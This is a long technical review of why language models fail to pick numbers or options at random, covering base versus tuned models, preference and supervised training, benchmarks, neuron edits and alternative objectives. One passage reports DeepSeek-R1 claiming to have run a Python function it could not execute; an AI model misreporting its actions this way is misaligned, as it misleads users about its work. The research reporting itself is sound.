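The last factor is the probability that the model stops after writing the number. Without it, the calculation would count some replies twice, because "17" begins with "1". In an invented example, a model writes "1" first 40% of the time, then adds "7" in half of those cases and stops in a tenth of them. Without the stop factor, 1 would get 40% and 17 would get 20%, although the 40% already includes every reply of 17. With it, 1 gets 4%, and 17 keeps almost all of its 20% if the model nearly always stops after the "7".

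The probabilities of all valid integers add up to the chance that the model gives a bare number. Ansari excluded models for which this total was below 10% and, for the rest, divided each integer's probability by the total. The calculation has no sampling error, but it omits unusual tokenisations, such as 17 split into "1" and "7" when the tokeniser has a single token for it. In a check on one small model, the most likely number had a calculated probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the valid answers in 5,000 sampled replies.

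Ansari started the tuned models' replies with "Answer: " so that the answer would come next. The base models saw two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, followed by the request and "A:". This removes the problem of opening phrases, but the formats still differ. The examples might have made the base models' answers more varied, or steered them away from the ends of the range, since neither answer was an endpoint. Giving the tuned models the same two examples would have tested this.

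Fifteen pairs of models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, gave usable answers. In the range 1 to 30, every tuned model's answers were less uniform than its base model's. The table gives the total variation distance from a uniform distribution for seven of the pairs, along with each model's most likely number.

| Model | Base distance | Tuned distance | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
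| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

A model that always gave the same number would have a distance from uniform of 0.967, and the tuned Gemma model was practically at that limit, giving 17 a probability of 99.96%. The base OLMo model gave its most likely number a probability of only 4.5%, compared with 3.3% under a uniform distribution. A common sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens typically added only 0.035 to the distance, so the concentration was in the models' own probabilities.

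The agreement of all 15 pairs is strong evidence, though weaker than 15 independent results, because eight of the pairs come from the Qwen family. Most of these base models spread their answers widely even in a question-and-answer format, although Wagner and Abend point out that a base model might in principle concentrate on one reply because questions in ordinary text usually have a single answer. Ansari switched off the reasoning that the Qwen3 models normally do before they answer, so their usual behaviour may be different.

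### Which numbers tuning removes

In the five ranges, base models typically gave the lowest and highest numbers 0.30 to 0.60 times the probability of an average number in between, and tuned models almost never chose either. Tuning therefore strengthened a bias already present after pretraining, and it did the same to some preferences for particular numbers. For example, 7 was the most likely number between 1 and 10 in 11 of 16 base models and in 28 of 33 tuned configurations (most tuned models appear twice, with and without the fixed opening).

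Round numbers are different. Between 1 and 100, base models gave the multiples of 10 (excluding 100, which is an endpoint) a combined 0.92 times their fair share, while tuned models gave them almost nothing. For other multiples of 5, the figures were 1.10 for base models and 0.16 for tuned models. The shorter ranges show the same pattern but contain very few round numbers. Between 1 and 20, for example, the only multiple of 10 that is not an endpoint is 10.

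Ansari compares these habits with a study by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Their results and those of three earlier studies totalled 1,770 answers, of which 28.4% were 7. Among people asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% chose 27, but only 15.5% of those asked for one in the seventies chose 77. Kubovy and Psotka argued that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous, and that 77 looks too obvious. They conjectured that 7 seems spontaneous because the other digits have some visible pattern. The digits 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is a midpoint, and the rest are even numbers or multiples of 3.

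Tuned models fit parts of this theory. They avoid endpoints, and between 1 and 100, 27 of the 33 tuned configurations favoured odd numbers after Ansari removed endpoints, multiples of 5 and each model's favourite. Without these exclusions, a model that nearly always answers 17 would appear to prefer odd numbers in general. In the ranges up to 20 and 30, a third of the configurations preferred even numbers. The models hardly avoided middle numbers, and the theory does not cover their avoidance of round numbers, which was the clearest new effect of tuning.

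The favourite numbers matched the human data only in the range 1 to 10. In the wider ranges, the most common favourites among tuned models were 14, 17 and 42, but none was the favourite in more than 42% of configurations. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models and lowered it in the other five. The base and tuned models had the same favourite between 1 and 30 in only three pairs. These results rule out the explanation that developers' training data teach every model the same "random" number.

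Ansari suggests that post-training data may contain human habits of number choice but does not test this. Researchers could search for examples directly in the post-training data of the Olmo 3 models, which are public. Data on human choices over the same wide ranges would also help, since Kubovy and Psotka's questions never covered more than ten numbers.

### Why preference training might favour typical answers

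Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation that starts with the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour such text even when it is no better, the score that guides preference training will include a bonus for being typical. Zhang and colleagues write the score of a response y to a prompt x as

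r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π_ref is the model before preference training, and ε does not depend on the response. The weight α measures the bonus for text that this earlier model finds probable. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, a known result gives the best possible distribution as proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the formula for r gives

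π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ affects their relative probabilities, and it acts like a lower temperature. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two equally good jokes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. Then γ is 5, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. Training has made the model repeat the first joke more often, even though no rater thought it was funnier.

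To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of responses that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses to the same prompt and measured how probable each response was under two large base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. A response that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating.

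However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more useful and more probable as text, so part of the estimate may reflect r_true instead of a bias. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the α in the derivation should therefore be 100 times smaller than the estimate, which would make the sharpening much weaker.

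Ansari's results show a further limit of sharpening. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them but cannot change their order. The base Gemma model gave 5 a probability of 6.0% and 17 only 3.1%, so sharpening alone would have favoured 5, not 17. The favourite changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. Supervised tuning, which normally comes before preference training, may have changed the order first, and the base and tuned models were given different prompts. Still, typicality as measured in the base model does not explain which number the tuned model favours.

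Small differences in the score could explain both the concentration and the varied favourites. If a model chose uniformly among 30 numbers and the scoring network happened to give 17 an extra 0.2 points, then with β = 0.05 the formula would multiply the odds of 17 by e⁴, or about 55, and raise its probability from 3% to 65%. A scoring network that favoured a different number would push another model towards that number. This is only a possibility, since none of these studies examined how scoring networks rate individual numbers.

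To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several at once with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. They reason that the most typical single joke is always the same one, but a typical list of jokes contains some variety. Across poems, stories and jokes, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request. Human judges rated the variety of joke pairs at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities, so nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. The probabilities added more for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

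*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for stated probabilities had no consistent advantage over its own prompt, which asks the model to list all answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% with the plain list and 87% with stated probabilities, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92% and 94%. These tests show that a tuned model can still produce varied answers when the prompt calls for them, but not that raters' taste for typical text caused the narrowing, because a list would produce more variety whatever the cause.

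### Supervised tuning and one answer per prompt

Preference training cannot explain all the narrowing, since the Tulu models became more predictable after supervised tuning alone. Supervised data usually contain one answer to each prompt, and the loss on a single example is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. A model trained repeatedly on a single coin-flip request answered "heads" can learn to answer heads every time. If the dataset instead has a thousand similar requests, half of them answered "tails", a model that treats the requests alike will learn an even split. The effect of supervised tuning depends on the range of answers in the data and on how far the model generalises between prompts.

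Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how varied the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models were through training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, across 15 tasks including mathematics, summaries and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two lines of models went through the same three stages with different data. The Think line learned from long chains of reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct line from a broader mix of answers.

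Supervised tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line. In the Instruct line, it removed 38%, and DPO removed a further 23 percentage points. The two lines ended with similar diversity, 38% and 34% of the original. A model's final diversity therefore gives little indication of which stage reduced it.

Part of the loss of diversity came from improved accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model on 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers only. About 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

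The Olmo 3 family also includes versions that skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow answers much, at least with these rewards. But these versions also changed less in other ways. For example, their stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons, while stories from the other two lines won more than 97%.

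Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that supervised tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow. They measure concentration by the chance C that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. For a fair coin this is 0.5, and for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time it is 0.82. If p is the distribution of answers in the tuning data's source and q is the model's, they prove that

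|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

The right side shrinks to zero as the next-token loss approaches its minimum, so a well-fitted model must repeat itself about as often as the source does. A model trained on limited data can repeat itself more or less often than the source.

To test this, they trained four small tuned models further on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four typically had a collision chance 1.6 to 2.9 times that of the human answers. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than the human solutions and others with less, and further training moved both groups towards the human level. Ordinary supervised tuning could therefore reverse the narrowing that earlier post-training had produced.

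The proof does not cover preference training, which has a different target. More preference data would bring a model closer to the best-scoring distribution, which may be narrow. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human preferences reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference to instruction following. The effect of changing the objective therefore also depends on the task.

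Supervised tuning is next-token prediction on new text, so when it narrows a model's answers, a supporter of the frequency account can attribute the change to the new data. This limits how strongly the effects of supervised tuning support the post-training account over its rivals. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, for example, the supervised stage of the Instruct line began from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Further training with the same kind of loss, on answers from more varied sources, restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

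## Why models fail to choose at random

A language model needs no knowledge of the world to answer a request for a random number. Any number in the range is valid, and the correct distribution over many requests is easy to write down. These requests are therefore a fairly clean test of the four accounts. The table gives each account's predictions for how a model will answer and for how its answers will change if one part of training is changed and the rest is kept the same.

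| Account | Request for a random number | New objective | New corpus | New post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction objective | The model favours numbers that are probable as text | The bias weakens or changes | The favourites change, but the bias towards probable text stays | The bias may shrink but persists |
| Training frequency | The favourites match counts in the training text | Little change | The favourites follow the new counts | Change only if the new data alter the counts |
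| Bayesian inference | Answers reflect a prior, which clear instructions should outweigh | Less Bayesian, unless the objective still rewards matching the text | The prior changes, and the favourites with it | Change through a new prior or a different way of updating |
| Post-training | Base models spread their answers, and tuned models concentrate them | Little change | Little change | Large change in the spread and the favourites |

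Here, a new objective means one whose best solution differs from the original's, so squared error would not count. Researchers can test the predictions about the request and about post-training on finished models, but they would have to train new models to test the predictions in the other two columns.

### Where the chance comes from

A language model's network has no internal source of randomness. For a given prompt, it computes the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences. The model can still choose uniformly, because the program that generates the text draws each token at random from those probabilities. If the network gives each of ten digits a probability of 10%, repeated requests will produce each digit about equally often. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that the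 network only has to supply the right probabilities.

Choosing a number at random is slightly harder when the number takes more than one token. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and is asked for a random number from 1 to 30. Eleven of these numbers begin with 1, eleven with 2, two with 3, and one with each digit from 4 to 9. The first digit should therefore be 1 with probability 11/30, but 4 with probability only 1/30. After writing a 1, the model should stop one time in eleven and otherwise add a digit, with all ten digits equally likely. At a temperature of 1, this gives every number the same chance. At 0.5, even a network that produced exactly the right probabilities would fail, because the probability of starting with 4 would drop from 3.3% to 0.4%.

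When a model reasons before it answers, the program also draws the reasoning tokens at random, and the reasoning may already have settled on a number before the answer begins. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) therefore mostly count the final answers of reasoning models instead of reading their probabilities.

### Coins, dice and numbers

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Hopkins and colleagues asked language models for sequences of uniform random numbers and did not always get an even spread. In 2024, Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that some popular models deviated markedly from random behaviour.

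In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests, such as flipping a coin and rolling a die. They collected five replies to each wording of a request and recorded the token probabilities. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability above 99%, whether or not the prompt called the coin fair. For the die, GPT-4.1 gave the number 4 a probability of 96%, which fell only to 92% when the prompt asked for a fair die. Five replies are too few to estimate a distribution, so the token probabilities are more useful evidence.

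Coronado-Blázquez ran a much larger test, asking six tuned models for "a random number" in seven languages, over three ranges and at six temperatures. Each combination was tested with 100 separate requests, for a total of 75,600 calls. The prompt did not require a uniform distribution. In the range 1 to 10, every model favoured 7 overall, and the models rarely chose numbers near either end. In the range 1 to 100, each model kept choosing the same few numbers at almost every temperature.

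The language of the prompt also mattered. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 to 100% of English requests for a number from 1 to 10, but to only 54% of Spanish and 34% of Japanese ones. Llama 3.1 8B preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian. Each model's weights were the same in every language, so a fixed ranking of numbers can't explain the differences. A frequency explanation would require separate counts for each language. That is reasonable, but Coronado-Blázquez attributes the biases to training data without testing such counts.

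Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for uniform random values, with 200 separate calls for each format at a temperature of 1. It answered 42 in 78% of requests for an integer from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for one from 1 to 10. It chose heads in 85% of coin flips and G in 47% of requests for a letter. When asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, its answers all fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

The next test excluded GPT-4o's most common answers. With 42 excluded, GPT-4o never gave it but answered 37 in 52% of calls. With 7 excluded, it answered 3 in 71%. The concentration therefore does not depend on one famous number, such as 42, which is associated with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Letters were less concentrated. With G excluded, K became the most common answer but made up only 16% of replies. Five other tuned models also concentrated on a single number between 1 and 100, though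 their most common answers ranged from 1 to 73.

These preferences could matter wherever someone relies on a model to be unpredictable. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, and told them to choose each equally often so that an attacker could not exploit their choices. An attacker who targets the least inspected server should succeed 75% of the time against a guard that chooses uniformly, but the success rate against these models was between 96.6% and 99.9%.

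### When the prompt states the odds

A request to choose uniformly at random leaves some room for interpretation, because no option is better than another. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) removed most of this ambiguity by telling models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When they requested a 45% chance of "1", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 calls.

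As the requested probability of a "1" rose, the share of "1" answers stayed near zero until 50% and then jumped to nearly 100%. All eight models tested showed this jump. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2 made almost no difference. A model with exactly the right probabilities would need a temperature of about 0.05 to answer "1" only 2% of the time when asked for 45%.

The stated odds also overrode strong preferences for particular words. With two options at 50% each, Gemini favoured "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien". But when the prompt gave the first-listed word in each pair a probability of 49%, Gemini never chose it, even when it was the word Gemini had favoured at 50%. Word frequency may decide the answer when the odds are equal, but it can't explain why a change of one percentage point reverses the answer.

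When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. With no percentages in the prompt, the model already favored A by about 665 to 1, and the 70% instruction raised this to about 2.5 million to 1. The model used the instruction to identify the likelier option but not to set how often to choose it.

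This step is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian predictor that samples its answers, because a clear statement of the odds should outweigh the predictor's prior and bring its probabilities close to the requested ones. The step does fit the responder Wagner and Abend describe, which is judged on accuracy and always gives the more likely answer. Yang and Zhang suggest that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer produced or strengthened the step, but they did not test models before and after such training.

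*UNPREDICTABENCH*, a benchmark by Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of random processes. Its 448 tasks include named statistical distributions, short programs with random outputs, shuffled lists and everyday situations such as the number of faulty parts in a batch. For each task, the researchers collect 100 independent answers and compare them with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model passes the task if the p-value is at least 0.0001.

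This threshold is lenient. With these sample sizes, a model passes if the largest gap is below about 0.22, so 70 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin would pass. Even so, no model passed more than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4.7%, while the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B passed 17.67%. The hardest tasks were shuffling and working out a distribution from code.

The main scores come from models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised scores somewhat but left most of the problem unsolved. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low, so the failure is not limited to small or old systems.

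### Describing a distribution

One possible cause is that models fail to identify the distribution they should sample from. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o either to sample from a distribution or to describe it. They used five targets, including a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and a uniform choice from 1 to 5. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target for some of the prompts.

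| Prompt | Type of request | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | One value per call | 0.52 |
| Naming the bias and asking the model to counter it | One value per call | 0.52 |
| Twenty examples drawn in the right proportions | One value per call | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | One value per call | 0.43 |
| List of 20 values | Description | 0.03 |
| Stated probabilities | Description | 0.03 |

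Describing the target correctly was easy, because the prompt stated the probabilities of 70% and 30% and the model only had to repeat them. But the correct descriptions do rule out a failure to read the instruction.

Jang and colleagues' survey test is better evidence, because the prompt did not contain the answer. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys once as each of 100 people, whose short descriptions gave an age, income, party and other attributes. The distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46. It was 0.22 when the model estimated the whole distribution of answers in one call.

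In a smaller set of repeated calls, the model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations of person and question. People who share six attributes still disagree, so its answers should normally vary. Matching the described people to the actual respondents did not help. The model's error in describing a question's distribution was also almost unrelated to its sampling error (correlation 0.008). If inaccurate information about the distributions caused the sampling failure, the model should have sampled better on the questions it described more accurately.

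Yang and Zhang also found that models can work out the right probability and then fail to follow it in the same reply. In one problem, a fragment of genetic code matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. The models correctly reasoned that they should assign the new fragment to A with 40% probability, but then almost always chose B. Ignorance of the distribution can't explain this, although it probably contributes to failures on the harder UNPREDICTABENCH tasks, where the model must first work out the distribution.

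### Converting a random seed

A model might instead represent the distribution correctly but be unable to compute a sample from it. Researchers can test this separately by supplying a random number, so that the model only has to apply a rule. Suppose a program draws 0.83 from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. To pick a whole number from 1 to 10, the model can multiply by ten and round up, which gives 9. To make a 70/30 choice between A and B, it can answer A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise.

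Gu and colleagues report that frontier models can convert supplied samples from one standard distribution to another. The models can also follow the code of a simple pseudo-random number generator, which deterministically turns a starting value, or seed, into a random-looking sequence. They do this in a written chain of thought, without running code. Both abilities can fail on more complex calculations, but the models can compute a sample from a simple distribution once they have a seed.

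Without an outside seed, the model has to generate its own. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and then apply the rule above. For the 70/30 choice, its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65 across 200 replies. The model applied the rule correctly, but because every number was below 0.7, it answered A every time.

GPT-4o, an older model, also often failed to apply the rule when there were more options. Its reply matched its own random number in only 37.5% of cases with five equally likely answers, and in 20% with five unequally likely ones. Even if it had applied the rule every time, a biased seed would have skewed its answers.

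DeepSeek-R1 also invented seeds in its visible reasoning. In one of Coronado-Blázquez's calls, the model had no clock but assumed the time was 3:14:23 PM, divided the 23 seconds by 5 and answered with the remainder, 3. In more than 60% of its calls, it proposed using a Python function for random numbers, and it often claimed to have run the function although it could not execute code. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to vary its answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers will be evenly distributed.

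A model also doesn't need to be able to convert a seed if its output probabilities are already right. Gu and colleagues switched off reasoning and read the probabilities that OLMo 3 7B assigned to the digits 0 to 9. The base version gave every digit between 6% and 14%, so the network's design allows a fairly even spread. The reasoning version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

### One value at a time or a list

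Many models that fail at independent sampling produce reasonable proportions when asked for several values in one reply. Jang and colleagues measured how these proportions changed with the length of the list. Each entry below is a distance from the target, based on 40 lists.

| Target | 1 value | 2 values | 5 values | 10 values | 20 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
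| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 50%, 20% and three at 10% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In separate conversations, the model has no record of its earlier answers, so it gives its most likely answer each time. In a list, each new value depends on the ones already written, so the model can balance the list by keeping count. Random sampling plays little part in this, since even a deterministic model could list every number from 1 to 5 once.

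Some of these lists are too even to be random. Forty lists of five values contain 200 numbers, and 200 independent draws from 1 to 5 would typically have a distance of about 0.06 from uniform. A distance of 0.00 suggests that almost every list contained each number exactly once, which would happen in only about 4% of lists if the draws were independent.

Yang and Zhang observed the correction directly. When asked for two answers with a 49% chance of "1", Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always gave "0" first and "1" second. With ten answers and a 15% chance of "1", about 18% of random lists would contain three or more "1"s, and about 20% would contain none. Most models' lists clustered heavily around exactly one "1". Qwen 3 was the exception, giving no "1"s in 98.8% of its lists.

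Including earlier answers in new requests has a similar effect. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all its previous digits, its new digits were reasonably close to uniform, but it tended not to repeat recent ones. When they gave it only the last digit, the results were strongly biased. A list is therefore suitable for someone who wants varied examples, but not for someone who needs independent draws.

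### Preferences learned in training

If models can state the distribution and convert a seed, the most plausible remaining cause is a preference learned in training. Earlier comparisons of base and tuned models pointed to post-training, but they usually gave the two versions different prompts. Jang and colleagues avoided this by changing the weights and keeping the prompt fixed. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's weights, multiplied the difference by α, and added the result to the base model. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the effect of tuning.

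For Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance from the five requested distributions rose steadily, from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25. The average probability of the most likely answer rose from 59% to 85% and then 95%. For OLMo 2 7B with only supervised tuning added, the distance rose less, from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410. Going beyond the released weights (α > 1) could damage a model in other ways, but this concern applies less to the increase below α = 1.

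More training does not necessarily have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, whereas the instruction-tuned model tested in its normal chat format reached 0.540. This supports the post-training account's prediction that a new corpus makes little difference to the spread. It does not show whether the extra text changed the model's favourites, or what a corpus with many requests for random numbers would do.

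The order of the options can matter as much as the options themselves. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", models preferred "up", which was third. When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models preferred "left" and "right", now third and fourth. The frequency of single words can't explain this change, because the words stayed the same. The Gemini models also tended to put the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in position C, again the third.

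### Do number counts predict the favourites?

Models may choose 7 and 42 because these numbers are common in the training text. Coronado-Blázquez and Gu et al. both suggest something like this, but none of the studies discussed here reports a direct test, which would count the numbers in a model's own corpus and check whether the counts predict the ones it chooses most often.

The reported results make it unlikely that models simply favour the numbers that appear most often in their training data. Tuned models avoid 1 and the multiples of 10, although small and round numbers are generally common in text. The favourites also depend on the range. Ansari found that 14 was the most common favourite between 1 and 20, leading in 12 of 33 tuned configurations, while 17 led in only 2. Between 1 and 30, 17 was the most common favourite, leading in 14 configurations. Both ranges include both numbers,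 and their counts in the corpus don't change with the prompt, so overall counts can't explain the switch.

A better predictor would be how often writers give each number when asked for a random one in a particular range. The answer 7 may be common after "pick a number between 1 and 10" even if 1 is far more common in general. Researchers could count these answers in the OLMo models' public training data, separately for pretraining and post-training, since base and tuned models often have different favourites. If the counts failed to predict either set of favourites, that would be evidence against a version of the frequency account that its supporters could reasonably accept.

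### Changing one neuron in Qwen3

Another approach is to look inside a trained network for the parts that affect its choice. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, searched three Qwen3 models, two with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, for individual neurons that changed the answer when switched off. A neuron here is a unit whose activity adds to the network's internal state. They selected neurons that made 17 more likely in the range 1 to 40 but left the favourites in three other ranges unchanged.

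They then tested each neuron on new wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 40. Switching off the chosen neuron raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B, from 15% to 95% in Qwen3-8B, and from 0% to 69% in the other 4-billion-parameter model. Switching off any one of 100 random control neurons with output weights of similar size raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points. The control neurons may have been less active, though, so switching them off may have been a smaller change. They found no single neuron that met the criterion in two larger models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

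In these networks, then, the neuron's normal activity makes 17 less likely when the range is 1 to 40. But the neuron does more than suppress that number. On one request for a number from 1 to 30, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 59.6% and 15 a probability of 40.4%. When Huang and Liu slightly increased the same neuron's activity just before the answer, 17 fell to 49.2% and 15 rose to 50.7%, making 15 the most likely answer. Yet 17 became more likely relative to 23, because 23 lost an even larger share of its probability.

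Both answers begin with the digit 1, and Huang and Liu had removed the edit before the network processed that digit. The text so far was identical with and without the edit, yet the next digit changed from 7 to 5, so the effect must have persisted in the values that the network stores for earlier tokens. When Huang and Liu swapped all the affected stored values between the edited and unedited runs, the second digits swapped too. The values from two layers accounted for about 68% of the shift in the log-odds of 7 over 5.

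They chose this prompt because the two answers were almost tied. With another wording, the edit only lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 from 10.9 to 10.6, so the answer stayed 17. Of twelve further wordings, only one met the conditions for the test, and its answer did not change either. The example shows how a small internal change can carry over from one digit to the next, but it doesn't measure how often such a change will alter an answer.

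The neuron also explains little of the difference between an ordinary request and one for a random number. Huang and Liu recorded its activity under one instruction and inserted that value while the network processed the other. They measured how far this shifted the distribution of answers towards that of the first instruction, with 0 meaning no shift and 1 a complete match. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the neuron's value scored −0.06, while replacing the network's whole internal state at the same layer and position scored 0.42.

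Huang and Liu say that how the preference for 17 arises in training is still an open question. Any of the four accounts could be true of a network with such a neuron, because the objective, the corpus and post-training all affect behaviour through the same weights.

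## Experiments that keep the data and change the objective

Researchers can train two networks on the same text, one with next-token prediction and the other with a different objective, to separate the effect of the objective from that of the text. If a failure disappears under the other objective, the text alone did not cause it. Next-token prediction alone may not have caused it either, because the failure may also depend on that particular text. If the failure remains, the text is not necessarily the cause, because the two objectives may share a property that produces it.

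### Other objectives for the same text

*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) defines multi-token prediction as a method in which a network reads the context once and predicts several future tokens from the same internal state. Masked language modelling, which was used to train the older network BERT, hides some tokens in a passage and trains the network to restore them from the text on both sides.

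Masked diffusion extends the same exercise to text generation. For each training passage, a program picks a masking rate between 0 and 100%, hides each token with that probability, and trains the network to restore the hidden ones. To generate text, the program starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

Masked training and next-token training both reach their lowest loss when the network's probabilities match the training text, but a masked model predicts each missing token from the visible tokens on both sides. A perfect masked model that fills in one blank at a time therefore produces whole passages with the same frequencies as a perfect next-token predictor. When the two behave differently, the cause must be what real networks learn when they don't reach that minimum, or how a program generates text from them.

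A model that fills in several blanks at once matches the text less closely than one that fills them in one at a time. Suppose a corpus contains only the numbers 17 and 42, equally often, with each digit as a separate token. The first digit is 1 or 4 and the second is 7 or 2, each half the time. A model that draws both digits at once draws them independently, so it will write 12 a quarter of the time and 47 another quarter, although neither number occurs in the corpus. Multi-token prediction has the same weakness if a program draws several tokens from one internal state.

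### Errors in writing and failures in training

A common objection to next-token prediction is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, it has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this objection concerns generation, when a model reads its own earlier output, and assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. If it has, a program that checks the output and backtracks could still recover the right answer.

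Bachmann and Nagarajan worry more about training itself. During training, the network reads the correct earlier tokens instead of its own output, which is called teacher forcing. These tokens can reveal so much of an answer that the network never learns how to begin one. Checking and backtracking can't repair this, because the model never learned a plan that they could recover. For any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor can in principle represent it, but training isn't guaranteed to find that predictor.

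### Finding a path through a star

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this with a star-shaped graph, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the links between neighbouring points in random order, then gives the centre and the end of one path. The model has to write out the path between them.

In a small invented example, the paths 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 8 → 1 → 6 both start at the centre, 7, and the task is to find the route from 7 to 4. The only decision is whether to go to 3 or 8 first. Working backwards makes the choice easy, because the only link into 4 comes from 9, the only link into 9 comes from 3, and 3 is next to the centre.

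Teacher forcing provides a shortcut for every step except the first. When the network has to predict 9, its input already includes the correct 3, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 3. The same lookup leads from 9 to 4. The network learns this quickly and then learns almost nothing more from the later points. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

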